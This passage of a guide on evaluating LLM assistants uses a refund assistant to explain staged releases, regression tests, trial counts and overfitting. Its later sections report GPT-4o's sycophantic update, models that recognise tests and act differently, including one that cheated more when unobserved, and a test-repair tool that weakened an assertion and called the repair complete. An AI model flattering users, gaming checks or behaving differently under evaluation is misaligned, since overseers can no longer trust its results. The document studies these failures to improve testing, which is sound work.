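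A record of overrides also helps the shop adjust its gate. If it overrides eight blocks in a year and all eight versions do well with customers, the margin is probably too tight. If several cause trouble, the shop should make overrides harder to get.

### Releasing in stages

A candidate that passes the gate did well enough on the suite, but real customers will ask questions that the suite doesn't contain. A careful team therefore gradually expands the group of people who use a new version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes this for whole models. The company contains a model in isolated environments during research, tests its alignment and monitors it closely while staff use it, and adds protection against misuse when it releases the model to the public.

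A smaller team can start with what Zhou calls a shadow deployment, in which the new version runs alongside the existing process and nobody acts on its output. The shop would send each customer's message to both versions, deliver only the baseline's reply and have staff compare the two. It would also disable the candidate's ability to issue refunds, so that no customer is refunded twice. Shadowing works best for the first reply in a conversation. After that, the customer is responding to the baseline, so the shop can't see how the candidate's own conversation would have gone.

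The next stage is a limited release with stopping rules that the team sets in advance, which Zhou also recommends. Suppose the shop gives the candidate to a random 5% of customers, which comes to 50 conversations a day, and staff grade all of them. At three minutes each, grading takes two and a half hours and costs $75 a day. About 10% of the baseline's replies are bad, so the shop would expect five bad replies a day. It decides to stop the release if staff find 11 or more in a day.

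| True share of bad replies | Chance of stopping on the first day |
|---|---|
| 10%, the same as the baseline | 1% |
| 13% | 5% |
| 30% | 92% |

This stage limits the damage from a serious fault. If 30% of the candidate's replies are bad, about 15 customers will get one on the first day, compared with 300 in a full release. A 3-point regression would usually go unnoticed for days. To catch one, the shop has to rely on its suite, or keep the limited release going for several weeks and compare the totals.

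Customers should stay with one version for a whole conversation, because the assistant might otherwise promise a refund and then refuse it. The baseline has to remain ready to take over. One misdirected refund is enough to stop the release, whatever the daily count. Switching back to the baseline won't recover the money, so staff also have to check every refund the candidate has already paid.

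## Turning a failure into a permanent regression test

Suppose the new version serves all the shop's customers, and one of them complains. She asked to return an unused $80 blender 31 days after delivery, and the assistant promised her a refund. The shop's payment software now blocks refunds on working items after 30 days, so the money never arrived.

The shop can apologise and correct the assistant's instructions, but a later edit could bring the mistake back. So it also turns the complaint into a test case that fails if the assistant makes that promise again.

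### From the complaint to a test case

Staff first save the whole trace, the order record, the date of the conversation, and the versions of the model, instructions and returns policy. They need a copy of the order record because the original will change as soon as someone resolves the complaint. The harness has to give the assistant the saved date. If it used the current date, the blender would be 32 days old tomorrow, and the case would no longer test the edge of the return window.

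Next, staff replace the customer's personal data with invented details. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records agents' failures and redacts sensitive data before storing anything. Software that redacts particular fields can miss a phone number typed into a message, so a person should also read the text. Staff can change the dates, as long as delivery and the request stay 31 days apart.

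They then try to reproduce the failure. In 40 trials, the assistant promises the refund 12 times, or 30%.

The original conversation has 14 messages, including some about a late parcel and a discount code. Staff remove one part at a time and run several trials after each cut. The failures continue without the messages about the parcel and the code. They stop when staff replace "I've had it about a month" with the exact delivery date, which suggests that the assistant uses the customer's estimate instead of checking the order. The shortened case needs only two messages. Staff read a few of its failures to confirm that the mistake is the same.

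The criterion states the rule that the assistant broke:

*Applies when the customer wants to return a working item more than 30 days after delivery. Fail if the assistant issues a refund or says that the shop will pay one. Otherwise pass.*

A criterion that required the words "the 30-day window has closed" would fail many good replies. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to methods from software testing that check relations between results instead of exact output. For example, if the assistant refuses a return on day 31, it should also refuse the same return on day 32.

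The shop then adds near variants, because an assistant that refused everyone would pass the day-31 case.

| Case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Unused blender, day 31 | No refund and no promise of one |
| Unused blender, day 30 | $80 refund |
| Unused blender, day 29 | $80 refund |
| Unused gift, ordered 45 days ago and delivered 20 days ago | $80 refund |
| Faulty blender, day 31 | $80 refund |

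To write the day-30 case, the shop has to decide whether the day of delivery counts as day 0 or day 1. The faulty blender case matters because stricter instructions about the 30-day limit could bring back wrongful refusals, the most common failure in the shop's first 100 traces.

Chawla and Koul's results show how much a test built from a single recorded failure can miss. They built tests from six incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number. Each test replays the model's recorded request, and all six failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired code, such as replacing "more than" with "at least", and the tests detected 51 of them. No test built from those recordings could have detected another 110, because those changes didn't affect how the code handled the recorded input. Similarly, only the day-30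 case can distinguish a 30-day limit from a 29-day one, because the day-31 case gives the same result under both.

Replay works well for testing the code around the model. The shop can replay the recorded refund command to check that its payment software still blocks it, and one run is enough because the code always gives the same result. But replay can't show whether the assistant has stopped promising refunds, because it only repeats the recorded promise. The shop needs to run new trials with the live model to check that.

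### How many trials the repair needs

If a failure occurs in a share p of trials, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 30%, eight trials give a 94% chance and nine give 96%, so the shop needs nine trials for at least a 95% chance. A programmer who tries only three times has a 34% chance of missing the failure.

By the same calculation, a few clean trials after a repair prove little. If the true failure rate were 28%, nine trials would all pass about 5% of the time. Nine clean trials therefore rule out only failure rates above about 28%, with 95% confidence.

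| Clean trials, with no failures | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 9 | Above 28% |
| 20 | Above 14% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

With more trials, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials. A repair that reduces the failure rate from 30% to 10% has a 39% chance of passing nine trials in a row, but only a 0.2% chance of passing 59.

A useless edit passes nine trials 4% of the time, so if an engineer or a coding agent tries ten useless edits, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will appear to work. The shop can guard against this by using nine trials to choose a promising repair and then running 59 new trials to confirm it.

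Requiring 59 clean trials can also reject a good repair. An assistant that still fails 1% of the time has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. If the shop allows one failure, it needs 93 trials to rule out a failure rate above 5%. It should choose between the two rules before it starts.

Nine trials of each later candidate, instead of 59, are enough to detect the original failure if it returns at its old rate, although a milder version could go undetected.

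### Checking the test on both versions

A regression test should fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) name the four possible results in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*.

| | Repaired version passes | Repaired version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version fails** | Fault-revealing | Invalid |
| **Old version passes** | Weak | Fault-enforcing |

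A fault-enforcing test is the most harmful, because it treats the fault as correct and fails when someone fixes the fault. To see how often language models write such tests, the researchers put faults into 145 past changes to three Python projects. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests had missed. A model then wrote tests for the faulty code and revised them until they passed.

Between 8% and 17% of the resulting tests enforced the fault, depending on the project, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After several later changes to the code, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced it. The faults were artificial, so the rates for real ones may differ. If a model writes the shop's expected result by copying what the assistant did in the trace, the new test will likewise enforce the fault by requiring a refund on day 31, so the expected result has to come from the returns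 policy.

When a system fails only sometimes, the shop can't tell from one trial whether its test is good or weak. The old assistant handles the day-31 case correctly 70% of the time, so it would usually pass a single trial and make a good test look weak. The shop should compare failure rates instead. Here, the assistant failed 12 of 40 trials before the repair and none of 59 after it.

The grader also needs to be tested. Staff save the original bad reply and a good one with the case, and confirm that the grader fails the first and passes the second. They can repeat this test whenever the grader or criterion changes, even after the old assistant is no longer available.

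The finished record might look like this:

```
name:      unused item, day 31
reason:    assistant promised a refund outside the window
source:    complaint of 12 May, personal data replaced
owner:     returns team
rule:      returns policy, section 2: 30 days from delivery
date:      12 May 2026
order:     blender, $80, delivered 11 April 2026, unused
fail if:   the assistant issues or promises a refund
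replies:   one known bad, one known good
before:    12 failures in 40 trials
after:     0 failures in 59 trials
variants:  day 29, day 30, gift, faulty on day 31
review:    when section 2 changes, or by 12 November
```

A future employee can learn from the reason what the case protects, and the owner decides what to do when the case fails. Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for each production incident write an eval for it, and suggests tracking how long this takes.

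### A published example

The insurer's privacy test in Anthropic's lesson, which caught the deletion of an instruction about logging, is a complete example of such a record. The coding agent's task is to add debug logging to the page that shows a claim's status. The file specifies which earlier version of the code to start from, which folders the agent may change, and five checks. Two run the project's tests and style checker, and a third fails if the agent removed any line from existing tests. The last two search the logs for personal data, one by checking labelled fields and the other by looking for a logged response.

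The harness deletes the checks from the agent's copy of the code so the agent can't find them, and grades the result with a copy of the checks made before the run. When the test fails, it prints the log entry that caused the failure, so a reviewer can see the problem immediately.

The case came from an approved code change, which shows that a team can write a regression test without waiting for an incident. But the harness runs the case only once before a configuration change goes live, and then once a night. If the change caused a leak in 30% of runs, the pre-release run would miss it 70% of the time. The nightly runs would have a 96% chance of catching it within nine nights, but the change would already be in use.

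### Drafting tests from prompt histories and failures

A prompt's edit history is another source of regression tests, because developers often add an instruction after seeing something go wrong. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that compares each version of a prompt with the previous one. A language model turns the differences into criteria and writes a check for each, either as code or as a question for a judge. If the shop once added "never mention a customer's other orders" to its prompt, the system might propose a check that replies don't mention them.

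The system also examines instructions that developers later removed, because developers often shorten a prompt to save money but still expect the same behaviour. The insurer's deleted logging instruction is a similar case.

A few versions of a prompt could produce more than 50 checks, many of them redundant or wrong. One lecture-summary tool had 14 prompt versions, and ten of its checks assessed the lecture's main argument. Other checks tested wording instead of meaning. For example, to enforce an instruction to avoid unrelated ideas, GPT-4 wrote code that searched replies for phrases such as "unrelated".

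SPADE therefore uses outputs that people have labelled good or bad to select a small set of checks that catches enough failures without rejecting too many good outputs. On nine real applications, with about 75 examples each, it selected 14% fewer checks than simpler methods and wrongly failed 21% fewer good outputs. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones probably write better checks, but the shop still needs labelled replies to find out which checks work.

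*ProbeAgent* (2026) starts from failures instead. It proposes an explanation for a failure, builds new executable tests to check it, and groups failures by cause. For the blender failure, the explanation might be that the assistant accepts a customer's estimate of the date. A new test could check this with a customer who says she bought her broken kettle "about a year ago". Variants of the blender test that change only the number of days would miss this problem.

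### Promoting cases that measure progress

Anthropic separates capability evals, which start with low pass rates and measure progress on difficult tasks, from regression evals, which should pass nearly 100% of the time. Once the system reliably passes a capability case, the case can "graduate" to the regression suite.

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to handle a message about two items, one faulty and one merely unwanted. The assistant passes 4 of 20 trials in March, 13 in June and all 20 in August. The August result is encouraging, but an assistant that passes a case only 90% of the time will still pass all 20 trials 12% of the time. With 20 such cases, the shop can expect two or three to look ready after any one run. The shop can instead wait until a case passes all 20 trials for three releases in a row, which would happen only 0.2% of the time for a case with a 90% pass rate.

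Promotion also changes the average score of the remaining cases. If 40 capability cases average 70% and the shop promotes ten that always pass, the remaining 30 average 60%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The shop should therefore compare versions only on the same cases. According to Anthropic, Descript runs one suite for measuring quality and another for regression testing.

### When the model changes

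A new model can break cases that nobody has touched in months, and the shop can't always postpone the change. A dated model name fixes the version only until the provider retires it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined public code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% came after the old model had shut down. Only 4.5% of their descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the changes added an assertion or evaluation line. Some teams may have tested without recording it, and the sample includes hobby projects. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, so the shop's suite should already be working when a notice arrives.

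A new model can score higher on average and still fail cases that the old one passed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. The new versions were better on average across the study's tasks, but on one set of programming problems, each failed between 17 and 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that its predecessor had solved. Each model had one attempt per problem, so some of these failures are probably on problems that both versions solve only some of the time.

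Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would break, using measures such as the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had shifted. No measure worked best for every task and update, so the shop can't rely on any single one to decide which old cases are safe to skip.

A regression may also affect something the main score doesn't measure. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compares current and replacement models on Python programming. It runs the generated programs to test correctness and speed, and uses separate tools to find errors and poor style without running the code. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at including the imports and declarations its programs needed. Programs from GPT-4o-mini were up to 80% worse on execution time than those from GPT-4o.

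Developers' own changes also caused regressions. Further training on other programming languages increased syntax errors by up to 12%, and combining a coding model's parameters with those of a general-purpose model reduced correctness by up to 18%. Readability and ease of maintenance changed little. These models are old, but the shop should still compare two models on each criterion separately, including response time.

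A regression test that uses a judge can also break when the judge's model changes. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched human grades more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the results that the older version had graded correctly.

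Switching the judge from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini reduced its exact agreement with people from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. The shop can use its saved replies to check a new judge. If the judge passes the original reply promising a day-31 refund, staff need to fix the judge before they use it to test the assistant.

### How permanent a test should be

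Brooks cited an observation that old bugs tend to return, which is a good reason to keep tests, but keeping every test unchanged takes time and money. If the shop has 50 failures a year and adds five cases for each, it will add 250 cases a year. Running each of those nine times would mean 2,250 conversations per candidate, which would take 12.5 hours if the harness ran them one after another at 20 seconds each. *AgentAssay* (2026) estimates that a statistically rigorous check needs even more trials, about 100 per scenario, or 5,000 runs for 50 scenarios. It proposes saving money by adjusting the number of trials to how much the agent's behaviour varies and by reusing recorded traces where possible.

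A large suite also raises more false alarms, so the shop needs to set a minimum number of passes, as with other flaky tests.

Cases also need updating when policies change. If the shop extends its return window to 45 days, the day-31 case will fail an assistant that correctly issues the refund. The record lists the policy section behind each case, so staff can find every affected case before the new policy takes effect and move the variants to days 44, 45 and 46. The harness could instead read the limit from the policy and calculate the dates, but then a typo in the policy would also change the tests.

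Automatic repair of outdated tests can quietly make them useless. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a case in which the software weakened an assertion to accept almost any value instead of a particular one, then marked the repair as complete. The shop can guard against this by having a person approve any change to a criterion and by checking that the repaired test still fails the saved bad reply.

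Even a well-maintained collection of past failures misrepresents overall quality, because it contains mostly problems the shop has already fixed. Suppose the assistant passes 99% of trials on 250 regression cases and 90% on 100 cases that represent ordinary customers. The combined score is 96%. If the shop adds another 250 regression cases next year, the score will rise to 97.5%, although customers will notice no improvement. The shop should use the regression suite to detect returning failures and estimate overall quality from a separate random sample of conversations.

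### Reviewing, merging and retiring tests

Anthropic found that its evals stayed useful when a dedicated team maintained the shared software and product teams and subject experts contributed most of the cases. A smaller company can put one person in charge of the software and have the owner of each case review that case twice a year.

| What the owner finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The policy has changed | Correct the expected result and the saved replies |
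| Good replies fail | Repair the grader and test it on the saved replies |
| Another case catches the same fault | Merge the two and keep the important variants |
| No candidate has failed the case for a year | Run it monthly and before every model change |
| The shop no longer offers the service | Retire the case and archive the record with a reason |

Merging two tests requires evidence that one catches everything the other does. SPADE uses this idea, called subsumption. For example, a check that a reply contains a list of at least two items also catches every reply with no list, so a separate check for a list adds nothing. If two refund cases have both passed all year, their results don't show whether they would fail together. The owner can run both on versions with deliberately planted faults. If removing the rule about gifts makes only one of them fail, the shop should keep both.

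Some cases should stay on the normal schedule no matter how long they have been passing. For example, refunding someone else's order is a serious enough failure to test for as long as the assistant can issue refunds.

### Choosing which tests to run first

A team with a large suite can first run the tests that a change is most likely to affect. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find them from a small sample. The system first runs every test on the old version and measures how the agent worked, for example how much time it spent testing its solution and how often it edited the same file. It then groups tests on which the agent behaved similarly and either mostly passed or mostly failed. The groups in the study contained 5 to 19 tests.

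After a change, the system runs one to four tests from each group on the new version. It uses the results to predict whether each group has become worse, improved or stayed the same, and lists the groups with predicted declines first.

Muse and colleagues tried this on the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, with two model changes and two prompt changes. They scored how quickly someone working down the list would find the groups that had become worse, with higher scores being better. CASPER scored higher than a random order every time, by between 8% and 49%. The largest gain (0.60 compared with 0.40) came from a prompt change with three tests per group, and the smallest came from a model change with one test per group.

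The practical saving is less clear. With 52 to 60 groups, running four tests from each takes 208 to 240 runs, almost half the suite, before the team has a list. The random order used no test results, so a fairer comparison would have ranked the groups by how many extra failures appeared in the same sampled runs. The evaluation used equal numbers of groups that had become worse and groups that had not, but in one of the model changes only 7 of 52 groups had become worse. It also counted any rise in failures as a regression, so a single test failing by chance could make a group count as worse.

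The shop would have to replace the coding measures with its own, such as whether the assistant opened the returns policy, and retune the system. With a few hundred cases, a simpler plan is probably enough. After each edit, the shop can run every case that cites an affected policy section, every case for a serious failure and a few from each remaining group. It should still run the full suite before a release, because an edit about late returns can change how the assistant handles broken kettles.

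## What a fixed rubric misses

The full suite tests a new version on the cases and criteria the team chose. A version can pass all of them and still serve customers worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of this happening to them.

### Releases that passed their tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the update had passed. Offline evals covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and safety evals tested mainly for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The results generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's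 behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it.

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings than to the testers' doubts. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. It then began adding sycophancy evals to its release process and promised to block releases over problems with deception or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative.

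The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared because it measured success with the same kind of rating used to train the update. The update had a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had three separate problems in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives their dates and causes.

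| Change | Result of testing | What users experienced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits | Claude seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March: delete old reasoning when a session has been idle for an hour | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use | A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
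| 16 April: limit the length of messages | No regression in several weeks of testing | Worse coding | 20 April |

The evals did detect the downside of the March 4 change, but Anthropic misjudged how users would weigh it against shorter waits, which no eval suite can determine.

Claude Code's instructions included a line asking for at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final replies. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evals to measure each line's effect. In one eval, the length line lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single bad result among many evals could be chance, but the same drop in two models is stronger evidence. Deleting the line also had little downside, so Anthropic didn't need to be certain.

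The company now plans to run a broad suite of evals on each model whenever it changes those instructions. It will also have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, and release changes gradually if they might make Claude less intelligent.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier case, in which the software that serves the models had overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and a third could remove the most likely next word from consideration.

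Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evals, performance measures, spot checks and trial releases to small groups missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Persistent complaints prompted the investigation, but privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic fixed or rolled back the faults and wrote evals that better distinguish working from broken software. It also added a test for unexpected characters and decided to run quality evals continuously on its production systems.

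### Why the tests missed the problems

Nobody had turned sycophancy into a release test. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it, so stating the principle wasn't enough. The refund assistant could have a similar problem. Suppose it correctly refuses a late return but agrees with an angry customer that the blender's maker is a fraud. That reply meets all four of the shop's criteria, and the customer may even rate it highly.

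Running more trials won't reveal a quality that no grader measures. Before each release, a staff member could read 30 of the candidate's conversations without the rubric and note anything odd. OpenAI's testers were right this time, but its account doesn't show how often testers have vague doubts about versions that turn out well. If the staff member has a similar doubt, the shop could hold the release briefly, turn the doubt into a specific criterion and grade both versions on it.

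Test cases can also differ from real use. O'Reilly's *Evals Are NOT All You Need*, by Aishwarya Naresh Reganti and Kiriti Badam, gives examples of questions a support bot's builders might not expect. One customer asks whether she can return an item if her dog chewed the box. Another says that a parcel marked as delivered never came and that he is moving next week.

Suppose the refund assistant handles 96% of simple messages correctly and 80% of messages that combine several problems. If 90% of the shop's test cases are simple, the assistant scores 94.4%. If only half of real messages are simple, customers get a correct answer 88% of the time. The shop can correct for this difference by scoring the two groups separately and weighting them by their share of live conversations, but only if its test suite already includes both kinds of message.

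In other cases the right criterion exists, but the harness never creates the conditions for the failure. Claude Code's memory bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A shop customer might ask for a refund at noon and answer the assistant's question after work. If the assistant has lost the earlier messages by then, it will ask for the order number again. The shop's rubric checks for repeated questions, but its harness sends every message within seconds, so it needs a case with a simulated gap of several hours. To catch misrouted requests, the shop also has to run some cases through the live service that customers use.

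Finally, an effect can be too small for the suite to detect. Anthropic's routing fault first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If such a fault raised the failure rate on those requests from 10% to 50%, the overall pass rate would fall by only 0.3 percentage points, far less than the noise in a suite of a few hundred cases. The fault later reached 16% of requests, where the same increase would lower the pass rate by 6.4 points.

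The harm was uneven, which made the average even less informative. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and their later messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. A specific check can work better here than a larger suite. For example, Thai characters almost never belong in an English reply about a kettle, so code can flag even one.

### Overfitting to a suite

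A suite can become more misleading as a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose an engineer at the shop writes 20 prompts, each with a true pass rate of 90%. She runs each once on 100 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be 95.2%, even though the prompt is no better than the others. A normal approximation gives a similar figure. The standard error is 3 points, and the highest of 20 results averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which gives 90 + 1.87 × 3, or 95.6%. This is slightly too high because the normal curve overstates how high a score near 100% can go.

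| Equally good prompts tried | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 93.4% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 100 | 96.7% |

These figures assume that the prompts' results are independent. If the prompts all tend to fail the same hard cases, the best score will be less inflated. Choosing the winner by its score is enough to inflate that score, even if the engineer never reads a case.

Rerunning the winning prompt on the same cases removes only part of the error. If the prompt won because the model happened to produce good responses in those trials, its score will fall back towards 90%. But if the prompt's wording happens to suit those 100 cases, it will score about 95% again and still get only 90% of new conversations right.

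The remedy is to score the winning prompt once on held-back cases that played no part in choosing it. If the shop scores all 20 prompts on those cases and picks the best, it will have the same problem again. It should therefore use them once per release, not after every edit. It should report the held-back score, even if the gap between the two scores could be due to chance.

If writing and checking a fresh case takes 15 minutes at $30 an hour, 100 cases cost $750, and the shop has to replace each case it uses to fix a failure. It can reduce the cost by setting aside some of the live conversations that its staff already grade. A new set may be harder than the last one, so the shop has to run the baseline on the new set too.

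### When nearly every version passes

A suite is saturated when a system passes all the cases it could reasonably pass, so the score has almost no room to rise. If the shop's assistant passes 98% of cases and a new version halves its failures, the score rises by only one point. The shop would need about 2,300 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. If the shop has 1,000 conversations a day, the new version would prevent ten bad replies daily.

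Adding hard cases is more efficient than adding easy ones. If the current version of the assistant fails 40% of a group of hard cases and the new version fails 20%, about 80 cases per version are enough to detect the improvement. The shop can find hard cases among its live failures. Reganti and Badam point out that a support bot with 5,000 conversations a day and a 95% success rate fails 250 times a day.

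Saturation can also hide improvements that the cases don't test. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company. Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's one-attempt coding evals didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built a new eval in which the model works as an agent, and the gains became much clearer.

O'Reilly recommends running saturated measures less often or retiring them. This makes sense for measures of progress but not for regression tests of serious failures. In *Eval Theatre*, Steve (2026) argues that teams should look for new kinds of failure when a model becomes much more capable, because the old suite will keep producing scores that no longer mean anything.

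### Good answers that fail

A fixed rubric can also reject an answer that its author would have accepted. This happened when Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays the customer while an agent follows a company's policy.

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days and exchanges of unused items for 60, and treats a replacement as a new delivery. A customer wants to return an unused blender after 40 days. The assistant explains that she can exchange it, then return the replacement within 30 days for a refund. The answer is accurate, and she is delighted. Whether it is a good answer depends on whose interests the policy protects, but the criterion for late returns fails any reply that says the shop will pay a refund.

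The person responsible for the returns policy has to decide whether the shop intended to allow this. If it did, staff should correct the criterion and regrade the baseline. If it didn't, they should close the loophole in the policy, because customers may find it too. Using the loophole differs from cheating on a check, because the assistant was open about what it did and broke no rule.

Such answers can make a more capable version look worse. If a candidate gives them in 20 of 400 cases and otherwise matches the baseline, it scores five points lower and fails even the gate's five-point margin. This is another reason to read the lost cases.

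### Models that recognise a test

Scores also become harder to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this with psychology studies in which people behave differently because they know they are being watched.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI lists test recognition as an important limitation of its own sabotage tests, because models that notice a test may change their behaviour and make the results unreliable.

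Recognising a test appears to influence some models' choices. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts, a judge linked signs of test recognition to a choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can adjust the audit's results to predict behaviour in normal use.

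*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempts models to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work is very tentative by peralice's own account, and this comparison used just one task.

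Tests can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which OpenAI's agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models behaved safely less often in evals than in comparable real use. Telling an agent it was in an eval made no significant difference. Telling it the eval's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

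These results are compatible with peralice's. The line in that experiment revealed both that there was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour. A model's belief about what a test measures may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

An agent may cheat far more often in use than in tests. Suppose it cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the shop's test cases, the suite will show a cheating rate of about 12%. If it mistakes only 5% of live conversations for tests, the true rate with customers will be about 33%. A larger suite would measure the 12% more precisely but wouldn't correct the underestimate.

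Steve doubts that an assistant recognizing a test matters much for an ordinary business product. He thinks a more common difference is that test messages are cleaner than real ones and come from someone who already knows what the failure looks like. That seems right for most refund requests, where the assistant has little reason to behave differently in a test. The shop can deal with both problems by building cases from real conversations, keeping the spelling mistakes, and replacing obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User".

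The shop can also measure the gap between test and live results directly. If the assistant passes 92% of 400 test conversations about faulty items but only 85% of 400 live ones, and the same graders scored both, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The shop should then not use 92% as its estimate for customers, even though the comparison won't show whether the assistant recognized the tests, the test cases were easier or something in the harness caused the difference.

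### Whether written evals are worth their cost

People who build AI products disagree about how much effort to put into written evals. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Willison says a robust approach to evals is the most important difference between well-engineered AI systems and careless ones. He also quotes Husain, who estimates that error analysis and evaluation took 60 to 80% of development time on his own projects.

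Boykis (2025), in *Walking around the app*, instead considers daily checks of live outputs the minimum for a serious product, and offline tests a welcome addition for teams that have the resources for them. The disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds, because error analysis also consists largely of reading real outputs. A team that has done this reading has already done much of the work of building its test suite.

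Companies that sell tools take stronger positions. In *A/B testing can't keep up with AI*, published by the evaluation company Braintrust, Li and Goyal (2025) argue that A/B tests are no longer sufficient and that evals are the future. One reason they give is that AI can now produce dozens of versions of a product, too many to build and try on users one by one.

Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals* replies that more versions bring more kinds of failure that nobody has written a test for. It says evals tend to become "a collection of issues you already know about". Raindrop recommends using about 100 cases to catch known problems, then releasing to a small sample of users and monitoring closely. The company sells monitoring and acknowledges this interest, but it also relies on evals to avoid breaking its own product.

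Raindrop says that an A/B test can give an answer within hours, but that depends on how many users a product has. Suppose a new version lowers the share of good replies from 90% to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the shop needs about 1,800 graded conversations with each version. With 1,000 conversations a day split evenly, the test takes three and a half days. If only 1% of customers get the new version, as in one of Raindrop's examples, the test takes about 100 days. A product with a million conversations a day could get the answer from 1% of its users in about two and a half hours.

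A/B tests also depend on choosing the right measure. GPT-4o's A/B tests looked good because users liked the replies. If a shop wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may accept the decision politely, and a test that counts complaints will miss the error. Written evals can check the decision against the shop's policy.

Using the product internally is another alternative. Anthropic first developed Claude Code from the feedback of employees and outside users, and added evals later. Steve argues that this approach suits coding agents unusually well because the people who build them also use them all day. It suits the shop less well, since its engineers rarely need a refund for a broken kettle. Even at Anthropic, internal use did not reveal the memory bug.

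Several practitioners argue for testing both before and after release. Reganti and Badam treat the two as parts of one cycle, in which live failures supply new test cases and measures. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* says that evals check whether a change meets a quality standard, while experiments check whether it benefits users. Spotify's teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary measures such as crash rates or the length of listening sessions, and Spotify says no eval had flagged those problems. The figure covers Spotify's experiments in general, so the share may differ for changes to a language model.

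Spotify also cites Qodo's case and says a controlled experiment would have revealed the new model's gains. That may be true, but Qodo solved the problem by writing a better eval. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026) introduces a talk by Michele Catasta of Replit, which makes a coding agent. It says most teams can't build evals that predict live performance and presents Replit's answer, which combines a benchmark that checks whether generated apps work with a loop of offline and online evaluation.

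A suite's value to the shop depends partly on how often the shop changes its assistant. At 15 minutes each, 400 cases cost $3,000 to write. Suppose the shop tests 50 candidates a year and five are three points worse than the baseline. The 5-point margin stops about three of those five, each of which would have cost about $2,500 if released. After subtracting the cost of false blocks, the suite saves about $6,200 a year. With only ten candidates a year, one of them worse, it saves about $1,200, and the shop might do better to write 100 cases and have staff spend more time reading live conversations.

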